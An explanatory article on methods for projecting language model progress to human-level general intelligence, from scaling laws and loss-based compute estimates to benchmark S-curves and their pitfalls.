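# Projecting language model progress to human-level general intelligence

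## What is being projected, and on what assumptions

Forecasters who project language model progress measure how fast the models have improved and extend that rate forward to estimate when they will reach human-level general intelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI). A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. AGI here means AI that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Other definitions are in use, and the projected date depends on which one a forecaster chooses.

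The date matters mostly because preparation takes years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, says that rules governments make early may be useless or harmful, while waiting for firm evidence may leave people unprotected. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) told European policymakers that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or sooner. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, reasoned in January 2026 that "if the exponential continues", AI can be only a few years from beating people at essentially everything (quoted in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide to the debate by the careers charity 80,000 Hours). Sceptics mostly dispute that condition or what follows from it. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, thinks that models which generate text piece by piece lack the world knowledge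 and planning ability that human-level intelligence needs, so reaching it will take a different design. His own guess in 2024 was that this was still several years to a decade away, and possibly much longer. Gary Marcus doubts the whole approach of training ever larger neural networks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the assumption that capable AI would change the economy quickly.

### Training a model and running it

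A neural network consists of simple calculating units in layers, joined by adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network text in units called tokens, each a word or part of one. The network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training software nudges the weights so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability, repeating this over trillions of tokens. The average error in these predictions is called the loss. A pre-training run for a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

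A model trained only to predict text continues a prompt as internet text might, which is often unhelpful. Developers therefore go on to use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. At first the scores came from people who compared answers for helpfulness. In the newer version, developers give the model problems whose answers can be checked without a human judge, such as solving a mathematical puzzle or writing a program that must pass tests. They have the model write out a chain of reasoning and reinforce the chains that reach a correct answer.

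This began to work well in 2024. 80,000 Hours illustrates the jump with GPQA Diamond, a benchmark, or fixed set of test tasks used to compare models. People with doctorates in the relevant field can answer most of its science questions, but outsiders cannot, even with half an hour on Google. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 did only slightly better than random guessing. OpenAI then applied reinforcement learning to a successor of GPT-4 to make o1, which scored 70% in late 2024, about the same as the doctorate holders.

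Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 operations by 2025, at a cost of roughly $500 million for the computing alone, and the compute used to train the biggest models was growing about fivefold a year. Algorithmic efficiency also improves, meaning that better methods achieve more with the same compute. Forecasters often multiply the two growth rates to get the growth of "effective compute". 80,000 Hours summarizes recent progress as a fourfold yearly increase in compute and a threefold yearly increase in what each operation achieves, which together would make effective compute grow twelvefold a year.

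Running a model costs money too, and developers charge for it by the token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million tokens that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. At those rates, a model that reads a 150,000-token book and writes a 5,000-token summary costs $1.40. OpenAI charges $10 and $50 for its GPT-6 Astra model. Longer reasoning costs more. OpenAI's models wrote over 100 billion tokens to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, which would cost more than $5 million at the Astra rate.

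*The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of the cost of running benchmarks, found that the price of reaching a given score had fallen by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, but that much of the progress at the top had come from using more expensive models. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks this reliance on more expensive models will last, because reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs, which users must pay for every time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of any fixed level of ability falls fast, and that Ord's estimate rests on little data.

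### Distance divided by rate

In its simplest form the projection is one division:

years remaining = (threshold − present level) ÷ progress per year

The threshold is the value of the measure that the forecaster takes to count as human-level.

Suppose the best model scores 600 on some index, the best score rises by 20 points a year, and human level is 700. Models would then reach human level in five years. If the threshold were 740, less than 6% higher, it would take seven years. If the threshold stayed at 700 but the best score rose by only 16 points a year, it would take six and a quarter. With both changes, it would take almost nine. Either change would seem small in an argument about what the index means.

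An error in the threshold shifts the projected date by the same amount however close the models are. At 20 points a year, a threshold that is wrong by 40 points shifts the date by two years. An error in the rate of progress shifts the date in proportion to the distance left, so its effect shrinks as models improve. Two forecasters who disagree only about the rate should therefore see their dates converge over time, but more data on the rate will not resolve a disagreement about the threshold.

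Many of the quantities in this field do not rise by a fixed amount each year. They multiply. A quantity that grows fivefold a year goes 1, 5, 25, 125, 625, and after five years has passed 3,000. On an ordinary chart the early years lie flat along the bottom and the last one shoots off the top. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples: the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. If a quantity starts at A and multiplies by g every year, then after t years it equals A × g^t, and its logarithm equals log A + t × log g. The second expression is the equation of a straight line with slope log g. So a straight line on such a chart means exponential growth, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. The division becomes

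years remaining = log(threshold ÷ present level) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Revenue provides a real example. 80,000 Hours puts the revenue of the leading AI developers at around $100 billion a year and guesses that systems earning $10 trillion would be close to AGI, in the sense of doing most remote work. Revenue would have to grow 100-fold to reach that level, which would take a little over four years if it tripled every year, or about 2.7 years at the 5.5-fold annual pace of the first nine months of 2026. 80,000 Hours calls $10 trillion an order-of-magnitude guess, because $1 trillion seems too low and $100 trillion too high. With yearly tripling, a tenfold error in the threshold moves the date by only about two years, the same delay that a 6% change produced on the made-up index.

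A large part of the appeal of exponential trends is that an error in the threshold changes the projected date relatively little, but this holds only if the growth continues. A forecaster who is vague about the threshold is in effect relying entirely on the growth rate.

### What the division needs

A projection of language model progress to human-level general intelligence is meaningful only if it has a measure of progress, a rate of improvement that persists, a threshold for human level in the same units as the measure, and inputs that keep growing.

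A benchmark score may show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. If so, we can't estimate the time left by dividing the remaining distance by the yearly gain. The essay *General capability* argues that questions about how fast AI is progressing, or whether it is speeding up, require a scale that is linear in capability, and that benchmark scores may distort such a scale in an unknown way. Suppose the best models of three successive years score 10, 20 and 30, and the threshold is 50. At 10 points a year, the threshold is two years away. Squaring every number preserves the ranking but gives scores of 100, 400 and 900 and a threshold of 2,500. Extending the latest yearly gain of 500 then puts the threshold 3.2 years away, even though the models are the same.

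Some measures are less affected by this problem because their units mean something outside the test. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay that otherwise questions benchmark charts, makes an exception for studies of how much faster people work with AI help and for the time horizons estimated by METR, a testing organisation. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert working time, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Hours have a fixed meaning, but going from one hour to two may not be as big a step in ability as going from ten to twenty.

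The rate is the requirement that gets the most attention, and the record does not support treating it as constant. Time horizons on METR's tasks doubled about every seven months before 2024 and have doubled about every four since. At the newer rate, covering the same distance takes more than 40% less time. The data alone cannot settle whether a forecaster should fit the whole history or only the recent part, because the answer depends on why the rate changed. The usual explanation is reinforcement learning, which could be a single boost or one of a series. 80,000 Hours leans toward a series, on the grounds that a new source of progress has turned up every year or two.

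The threshold has to be a value of the measure being projected, and it has to correspond to what the forecaster cares about. The human expert score on GPQA Diamond meets the first condition but not the second. o1 matched that score in 2024 but could not do most of the experts' work, since very little of a scientist's job consists of answering exam questions.

The formula is written in terms of years, but it depends on inputs it does not show. Models improve because people add money, chips and researchers, and a steady yearly trend usually means that they have been adding more of these every year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series from a research group that tracks the industry, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter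 has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The largest training runs cannot keep growing fivefold a year on a supply that grows at half that pace, unless they take an ever larger share of it. The research workforce has grown too. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. If growth in compute fell from fourfold to twofold a year, with efficiency still tripling, effective compute would grow sixfold a year instead of twelvefold, and any given gain in effective compute would take about 40% longer.

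### Other ways of forecasting the same date

Extending a measured trend is one of several forecasting methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, sorts the quantitative work into expert surveys, prediction markets, compute-centric models and trend extrapolation. The review also counts large technology firms' investments as an indirect signal. Language models drafted most of its prose, and the researchers directed and checked it.

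Surveys collect researchers' opinions, which draw on what they know about obstacles that don't appear in charts. But surveys don't show how researchers reached their dates, and the answers depend heavily on how the question is framed. In one large survey of AI researchers, asking about the full automation of labour instead of machines that outperform people at every task moved the median date by 69 years. Experts also differ widely on narrower questions. In 2025, one expert panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, which it did in 2026. A quarter of the panel gave an 81% chance, and another quarter gave 30%.

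Prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Metaculus reward people for accuracy, and their forecasts change within days of news. They have a good record on short-term questions. Their questions about AGI must be ones that someone can eventually settle, so the target is narrower than what most people mean by AGI. Sarma and colleagues suspect that this makes the forecast dates earlier.

Compute-centric models closely resemble extrapolation. Ajeya Cotra published the best-known one in 2020. It uses compute as the measure and derives the threshold from estimates of how much computation the human brain performs. Those estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to them can shift the projected date by decades. Later versions add a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

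Economic models start from production and estimate how output changes as AI takes over tasks. One of them, GATE, combines a forecast of AI capability with a model of the whole economy. Economists are often predicting a later event than computer scientists are. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption, so a forecast of AGI by 2030 and a forecast of no great effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. The big technology companies planned to invest over $300 billion in 2025, but this is limited evidence of what AI will achieve. The firms investing are often the ones making the boldest forecasts, and some may be spending mainly for fear of falling behind a rival.

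Extrapolation's advantage over all of these methods is that anyone can check it. The data points are public, so readers can see how well the line fits them and whether next year's models fall on it. But extrapolation cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Surveys, markets and compute models have all moved toward earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues regard this agreement as strengthening the evidence. They probably give it too much weight, because the researchers who answer surveys and the forecasters who trade on AGI questions look at the same charts of compute, test scores and task lengths. A fault in the trend lines would very likely affect their forecasts too.

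## Projecting from errors in text prediction

The earliest projections for language models used the loss, the average prediction error that pre-training reduces. A forecaster who knows how quickly the loss falls as compute grows, and how well people predict text, can calculate how much compute a model would need to predict text as well as people do. The argument for equating that point with general intelligence is that, to predict the next line of a proof or a quarrel as well as a person can, a model would seemingly have to learn logic, cause and effect, and facts about the world about as well as a person has.

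The loss on a single token, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.3. Researchers also use perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. An average loss of 2.3 nats gives a perplexity of 10, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

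### Scaling laws and irreducible loss

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed three power laws:

loss = (8.8 × 10^13 ÷ N)^0.076

loss = (5.4 × 10^13 ÷ D)^0.095

loss = (3.1 × 10^8 ÷ C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Each law holds when the other two quantities don't limit performance. The exponents are small, so returns diminish. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. But some of the trends stayed straight across seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so it was tempting to extend them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*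 (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, carried the compute trend two orders of magnitude further and found at most a slight departure from it.

The loss can't fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. If a document records the tosses of a fair coin, even a perfect predictor loses 0.69 nats per toss. The loss that no model can remove is called the irreducible loss, and it equals the entropy of the text. The three formulas above have no term for it, so Kaplan and colleagues said that the trends must eventually level off. They also found that two of their laws would conflict before then. Their recipe for efficient training added text slowly as compute grew, so at some point the compute law would predict a lower loss than the data law allows for that amount of text. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 10^4 petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.7, with the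 numbers uncertain by a factor of ten either way, and conjectured that 1.7 might be close to the entropy of language.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote the irreducible loss into the formula. They fitted it to more than 400 training runs:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The 1.69 is the irreducible part of the error. The second term is the error added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the error added by limited training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute is roughly 6 × N × D. A developer with a fixed compute budget can look for the split between parameters and tokens that minimizes the sum of the last two terms.

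The two teams disagreed about that split. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan's team would have made the model 5.5 times bigger and used 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann's team would have increased both about 3.2-fold. Hoffmann's team traced much of the difference to how Kaplan's team had trained its models. In every run, Kaplan's team had gradually shrunk the adjustments to the weights over the same fixed number of tokens, which made shorter runs perform worse than they could have. To test their split, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as an older model, Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Their formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993 and Chinchilla 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937. Chinchilla's total loss is only 3% lower, but the reducible part is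 almost a fifth lower, and Chinchilla scored over seven points higher on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark.

The formula fits the runs used to derive it better than it predicts larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to the smaller runs in Hoffmann's data and found that its errors in predicting the larger runs grew as the gap in compute widened. Hoffmann's team also used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data, and two of them differ about fivefold on how much compute a ten-trillion-parameter model should get. These discrepancies may not matter much for planning the next training run, but a forecast of human-level AI has to extend the curve much further.

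### The 2.2-million-fold calculation

In 2020, in an online forum discussion about GPT-3, one participant asked where human level would lie on the graph of loss against compute, and another worked out an answer. The calculation used the curve from the GPT-3 paper:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, which gives a loss of 1.734. The participant assumed that a person's loss would be about half that, 0.86. Dividing one loss by the other removes the 2.57 and leaves

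extra compute = (1.734 ÷ 0.86)^(1 ÷ 0.048) ≈ 2.2 million

So human level would take 2.2 million times the compute of GPT-3, or about 7 × 10^29 operations. Because the exponent is small, this estimate is very sensitive to both the target and the exponent. Halving the loss exactly, to 0.867, would take only 1.9 million times the compute, so rounding the target by less than 1% raised the requirement by almost a fifth. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.050, halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

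The participant then turned the compute into dates in two ways. If the compute of the largest projects continued to double every 3.4 months, models would reach the required amount in a little over six years, around 2027. The другой estimate was based on price. GPT-3 had cost about $5 million, so the human-level model would have cost around $10 trillion in 2020. If the cost of a given performance halved every 16 months, the price would fall to $1 billion by 2038. Both estimates used the same threshold, so the 11-year gap came entirely from assumptions about money and efficiency. Compute has since grown more slowly than the first estimate assumed. Doubling every 3.4 months would have meant more than elevenfold growth a year, but actual growth was fivefold, and the largest runs of 2025 used only a few hundred times GPT-3's compute.

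The assumption that people make half of GPT-3's error came from LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6 on it, and GPT-3 had 3.0, or 1.92 when the prompt included worked examples. OpenAI had put human perplexity between 1 and 2 without giving a source. The test apparently included only passages whose last word people could guess, so the participant thought the human figure was nearer 1 and concluded that GPT-3 made around twice a person's error.

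The participant presented this as a guess, but it is less reliable than it looks. The scaling law is about loss, so the perplexities have to be converted, which gives GPT-3 a loss of 1.10 nats without examples and 0.65 with them. If human perplexity is 1.5, human loss is 0.41 nats, and GPT-3's is 2.7 or 1.6 times as high. If human perplexity is 2, human loss is 0.69 nats, and GPT-3 with examples already does better. If it is 1, human loss is zero, and no amount of compute is enough to match it. The calculation also took a ratio for passages selected because people can finish them and applied it to web text in general, where most next words are much harder to guess.

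An earlier comment by the same participant said that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73. This appears to mix up units. A perplexity of 10 is a loss of 3.3 bits or 2.3 nats, and GPT-3's figure is in nats, so the loss fell by about a quarter. If that was enough to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3, halving the loss is a demanding requirement.

The irreducible loss is a bigger problem. GPT-3's training compute, 3,640 petaflop/s-days, was already within a factor of three of the point where Kaplan's team expected their laws to break down, but the calculation extends the curve by another six orders of magnitude. Hoffmann's formula gives GPT-3 a loss of about 2.00, of which 1.69 is irreducible, so no model could halve it. (The two teams' losses aren't directly comparable, because they used different text and tokenized it differently, but in either case halving the loss would take it far below the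 estimated entropy.) Halving only the reducible part would take about 90 times the compute under Hoffmann's formula. Depending on which error and which formula a forecaster uses, halving the error could therefore take about 90 times the compute, take two million times the compute, or be impossible.

### How well people predict text

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) measured how well people predict text, using two online games. In the first, 60 participants guessed each next token in random stretches of web text and saw the right answer after each guess. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every player. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made over 500 guesses,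 which took about five hours, were right between 26% and 32% of the time.

Models give a probability for every token rather than just guessing the top one. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for each word of a text, so the second game showed participants a passage and two candidate tokens, the real one and one generated by a small GPT-2 model. Participants said how likely each was to be the real one. The researchers used 1,640 such comparisons to estimate human perplexity, which was worse than the small GPT-2's.

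The second result is the weaker of the two. Perplexity heavily penalizes overconfidence, people are bad at giving calibrated probabilities, and some players found the scoring hard to follow. Shlegeris and colleagues also found that the gap in the first game narrowed considerably when they counted only tokens that are whole words, so people may have been struggling with the odd way models split up text. Still, "human level at text prediction" most naturally means guessing the next word as well as people do, and by that measure GPT-3 was well past human level in 2020. An older comparison favored humans, with a perplexity of 12 against GPT-3's 20.5, but the two figures came from different sets of text, and the human one was extrapolated far beyond the available data.

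So the distance that the forum calculation tried to measure was probably negative. This counts against the argument that a model has to be generally intelligent to predict text as well as people do, because GPT-2 predicted web text better than people but plainly couldn't reason like them. Part of the explanation is that prediction and writing are different tasks. A writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to judge how likely each possible continuation is, which depends partly on trivia about spelling, formatting and how often rare names occur. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may predict better because they store more general knowledge than any person, and that a good predictor may still be bad at planning.

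Human ability also doesn't set a ceiling on text prediction. Suppose a web page lists the results of an experiment. The scientist who wrote the page only had to run the experiment and copy down the numbers, but a model that predicted them in advance would need to understand the subject better than the scientist did. Improvements in loss could therefore remain meaningful long after models passed people, but they would have to be compared with something other than the human score on the same test, which isn't a useful threshold.

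### From loss to benchmark scores

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020) made that comparison with benchmark scores. The GPT-3 paper reported results for eight models of different sizes on a wide range of language tests, from translation to arithmetic. Finnveden asked what loss a model would need to do nearly as well as possible on these tests, and how much it would cost to train a model to reach it.

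Finnveden first put the scores on a common scale by subtracting the score expected from random guessing, then dividing by the gap between that and the best possible score. On a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing gives 25%, a raw score of 70% becomes 60%. Where the paper reported a human score, Finnveden set the best possible score about 5% above it. The tests fell into 11 categories, which the overall average weighted equally. Otherwise, the ten arithmetic tests, where scores jumped suddenly at the largest model size, would have made progress look as if it was accelerating.

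Finnveden then plotted the scores against the logarithm of each model's loss. Plotting them against size would have been misleading because all eight models had trained on the same 300 billion tokens. That was far more than the small models needed, so they were unusually good for their size. Using loss assumes that two models with the same loss do about equally well on the tests, whether they reached it through size or data. Scores in most categories rose in a fairly straight line and at similar rates. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling letters and a set of questions that people wrote specifically to fool language models.

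A straight line can't continue past 100%, so Finnveden extended the trends with S-curves as well as straight lines. The straight lines probably reach scores above 90% too early. The S-curves are steepest at 50% and flatten after that. Finnveden thought they were a better central guess, but more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic. The scores are so noisy that nobody can tell where an S-curve will bend until well after the bend.

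The last step converted loss into compute and money. Finnveden used a law from Kaplan's team that covers model size and data together, because the compute law would soon lead to the contradiction described above. For each loss, the joint law gave the combination of parameters and tokens that required the least compute. Finnveden multiplied parameters by tokens, then by six, to get the number of operations, and priced these at 2.4 × 10^17 per dollar.

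Near-perfect scores seemed to require at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, which would cost about $1 billion at 2020 prices. Finnveden thought models would more likely than not reach such scores with 100,000 to a million times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better methods might cut this to $10–100 billion, and cheaper hardware over the following five to ten years might cut it further, to $1–10 billion.

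Finnveden did not treat near-perfect scores as human-level general intelligence. The tests gave little evidence of a model's ability to plan over the long term or come up with new scientific ideas, and a model that did almost perfectly on them could still be much worse than people at many important tasks. Finnveden expected such a model to be good enough for customer service, routine assistant work and some research assistance, but not for most of the economy. The result also roughly agreed with a brain-based estimate of the size a transformative model would need, though that estimate had such a wide range that many results would have agreed with it.

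The follow-ups are a fair test of the method because the new models came out after the trend lines were drawn. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden added Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. A 2023 update added PaLM-2 and GPT-4 and switched to Hoffmann's formula. The switch alone brought the projected scores closer, because the formula describes a way to reach a given performance with less compute. PaLM-2 landed about where the trend predicted, judging from a leaked report of its size. For GPT-4, Finnveden had scores on only four of the more than 20 tests and an outside estimate of its training compute, 2 × 10^25 operations, or about 60 times GPT-3's. GPT-4 beat the trend on school science questions, fell short on two tests of reading and common sense, and matched it on the fourth, and its average across the four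 was right on the trend line.

That is a good result for an extrapolation from eight models in a single paper, though weaker than it sounds. GPT-4 also had three years of better methods and extra training, so Finnveden would have expected it to score above the line. Scores were also nearing the maximum the tests could measure. Finnveden estimated in 2023 that reaching a 90% average would take about ten times more compute, and 95% about a thousand times more. The projection held up as a forecast of those scores, but it couldn't be used to predict what would come after them.

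At Finnveden's 2020 price, 10^26 operations would cost about $420 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the computing cost of a run that size at roughly $500 million. The comparison doesn't show the fall in hardware prices that Finnveden hoped for, though the two figures may count costs differently.

### Epoch's direct approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, interpreted the loss without benchmarks or a human score, by asking how much text a judge would have to read to tell a model's writing from a person's. They reasoned that if even an expert can't tell the two apart over the length of a scientific paper, the model must be able to do what the writer of a scientific paper does. Epoch AI calls this the direct approach.

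The reducible loss turns out to measure exactly this. Picture an ideal judge who knows the true probabilities of human text as well as the model's. Each token of human text gives this judge some evidence about where the text came from, and the average amount, in nats, equals the reducible loss. For Chinchilla this is about 0.25 nats per token. To be 90% sure the judge needs odds of 9 to 1, which is 2.2 nats, so about nine tokens will do. As the reducible loss shrinks, the judge has to read further:

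tokens needed ≈ slowdown × 2.2 ÷ reducible loss

The slowdown accounts for the fact that real judges miss most of the evidence. A slowdown of 50 means a person needs 50 times as much text as the ideal judge, or about 450 tokens in Chinchilla's case. Epoch AI used a median of 53 from an internal poll because nobody had good data on how quickly trained people spot machine text.

The forecaster then chooses a length, works out the reducible loss it requires, and uses Hoffmann's formula to find the compute. Barnett and Besiroglu averaged their colleagues' guesses about the length needed for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The guesses centred on about 20,000 tokens. With a slowdown of 53, the formulas give about 10^34 or 10^35 operations, at least 100 million times as many as the largest training runs of 2025 used.

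They presented this as an upper bound. A model that is indistinguishable from a competent person must be competent, but competence doesn't require this. For example, a program may play Go brilliantly in a style no human would use. Imitating people so closely that an expert can't tell the difference is therefore harder than doing their work, and developers may find an easier route to competence. The bound is soft, because the scaling law may not hold over so many orders of magnitude, and a judge might overlook rare mistakes that matter a great deal in practice. Also, a model that perfectly imitates the average web page has only matched the people who write such pages.

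The main weakness is that the answer depends heavily on guesses. In Hoffmann's formula, the reducible loss falls so slowly that text ten times as long requires about three million times the compute. Epoch's range for the slowdown, from about 10 to 290, is alone enough to change the compute by a factor of several billion. The first version of the estimate gave some probability to amounts of compute that developers had already used, and had to be adjusted because transformative AI hadn't arrived. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed experiments to narrow the range, such as paying volunteers to reveal a text word by word until they were 90% sure of its origin.

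With the default inputs of 2023, the model's median date for the arrival of transformative AI was 2036. That date comes from using an upper bound on the computation needed as a best guess. Barnett's estimate at the time centred on about 10^32 operations with 2023 methods, hundreds of times lower than the bound, with a margin of three orders of magnitude either way. A bound this high is compatible with nearly every date that forecasters argue about.

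### Why forecasters moved away from loss

All of these methods assume that models with lower loss are more capable, and that developers make models more capable mainly by lowering loss. Both assumptions described progress reasonably well up to about GPT-4. Kaplan's team had already warned that smooth improvements in loss might hide sudden changes in what models can do, and GPT-3's jump in arithmetic was an early example.

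Reinforcement learning further weakened, by a wide margin, the connection between a model's prediction error and its abilities. It rewards a model for reaching correct answers, whether or not its output resembles text on the web. A model trained this way can become far better at mathematics while predicting web pages no better, or even slightly worse. A formula for pre-training loss could not have predicted o1's expert-level score on GPQA Diamond, because such a formula covers only the training before reinforcement learning starts.

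Longer reasoning at run time causes a separate problem for forecasts based on loss, because it can raise a model's success rate without changing its weights or its loss. Suppose a training text contains a hard sum followed by its answer. The loss depends on the probability the model gives to the answer without working it out first. In use, the same model can write out a thousand tokens of working and then get the answer right. Its success rate therefore depends on how much computation the user is willing to use.

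Projecting from loss also has practical problems. The loss depends heavily on the text used to measure it. Hoffmann and colleagues reported 0.34 bits per byte for Chinchilla on program code and 1.11 on mathematics problems. Comparing two companies' models would require using the same text and correcting for how each model divides it into tokens, and companies no longer publish enough to do this. Finnveden already had to rely on a leak for PaLM-2 and an outsider's estimate for GPT-4. Developers also often train smaller models on more text than Hoffmann's recipe recommends, because small models are cheaper to run, so a model's training compute now predicts its loss less well.

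Developers can still use the scaling laws as Hoffmann's team intended, to decide how to divide a budget between model size and data before an expensive training run. But to forecast human-level general intelligence, they would now mostly need to know what happens after that run.

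## Projecting from test scores and combined indexes

When pre-training loss stopped tracking what models can do, forecasters began relying more on test scores. A score counts the tasks a model completed, which is closer to what people want to know. But a percentage can't go below 0 or above 100, so a trend in it can't stay linear for long.

### Where the curve bends

Guessing sets the floor, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Between floor and ceiling, scores usually follow an S-curve:

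score = floor + (ceiling − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the date or the logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which the score is halfway between its floor and ceiling, and k is the steepness of the curve. The number of points gained from the same step in x depends heavily on the starting score. With a floor of zero and a ceiling of 100%, a step that raises a score from 50% to 73% would raise a score of 90% to 96%, and a score of 98% to just past 99%.

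Scores near a test's floor are mostly noise. In data that Epoch AI published, Meta's small Llama 3.1-8B scored 3% on a mock version of the AIME, a contest for strong American high-school mathematicians, while GPT-4 scored 1%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-4 scored 92% and Llama 3.1-8B scored 82%.

Extrapolating from scores this low is unreliable. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 1% on the mock AIME, and GPT-4 Turbo, from April 2024, scored 7%. A straight line through those two scores reaches 50% around the end of 2031, while an S-curve from 0% to 100% reaches it in August 2025. If GPT-4 had scored 2%, the S-curve would reach 50% in May 2026, nine months later. o1 scored 73% in December 2024, and reinforcement learning probably explains most of the jump. Nobody could have made these forecasts before then, because this version of the test came out that month.

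Early scores don't show where the ceiling is either. Suppose models will eventually answer nearly every question on one test, but half the questions on another need an ability that current methods never produce. Scores in successive years might be 0.7%, 1.8% and 4.7% on the first test, and 0.7%, 1.8% and 4.5% on the second. Six years later, they are 95% and 49%. The early scores are so similar because the lower part of any S-curve is almost exactly exponential, and an exponential contains no information about where growth will stop.

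### Saturated, leaked and adversarial tests

A test is often nearly useless by the time the bend is visible. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, with scores too close to the maximum to separate models. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, GPT-5 scored 27% on the three easier tiers in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page now reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning. Scores on such tests can hardly rise further, however much models improve, and a forecaster could easily mistake that for a slowdown.

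Test questions and answers posted on the web can also end up in the training text, and a model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. Sarma and colleagues note that researchers have documented such leaks across widely used tests. Leaks can make the trend steeper as well as higher, because newer models have had more chances to train on the questions. Test writers can keep the questions private or replace them every month, but a test that changes every month can't provide a long trend unless someone works out how hard each version is.

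Some test writers keep only the questions that current models get wrong. This keeps a test useful for longer, but it distorts the trend in scores. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting each of 1,000 equally hard questions right, and the writers keep the 400 or so that it missed. Its official score is zero, but on a second attempt it would get about 240 of them right. A later model that is no better would therefore score about 60% and appear to be a large improvement.

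Choosing tasks that models fail at can also partly select for a real weakness that a better prompt would fix. Suzgun and colleagues (2022) assembled BIG-Bench Hard from 23 tasks on which language models had scored below the average human rater. When they prompted OpenAI's Codex model to write out its reasoning, it outscored the average rater on 17 of them.

### Predicting scores from compute

Extrapolating against compute avoids some of these problems, because a forecaster can use many models of different sizes instead of only the few that set records. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested this with scores from MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. The data covered 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, across five orders of magnitude of compute.

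Like Finnveden, the researchers compared models by their loss, which they estimated from parameters and training tokens. They expressed this loss as "scaled compute", the amount of compute that would give the same loss if the developer had split it optimally between model size and data. They then fitted S-curves to the weaker models' scores and checked the predictions against the stronger models' held-out scores.

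For whole benchmarks, predictions one order of magnitude ahead were off by six percentage points on average, and the error grew with distance. Six points matter more near the top of the scale than in the middle, since going from 90% to 96% is as large a step on the S-curve as going from 50% to 73%. The method also needed some models whose scores had already begun to climb, because scores near the floor gave little sign of when the steep part would start.

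Individual tasks were much less predictable. The error was below 10% for over half of them but far larger for a minority, particularly tasks with multiple-choice scoring. Even so, the fits were more accurate than both chance and a simple guess based on each task's average. Epoch AI thinks earlier researchers found scores unpredictable partly because they had looked at too few models.

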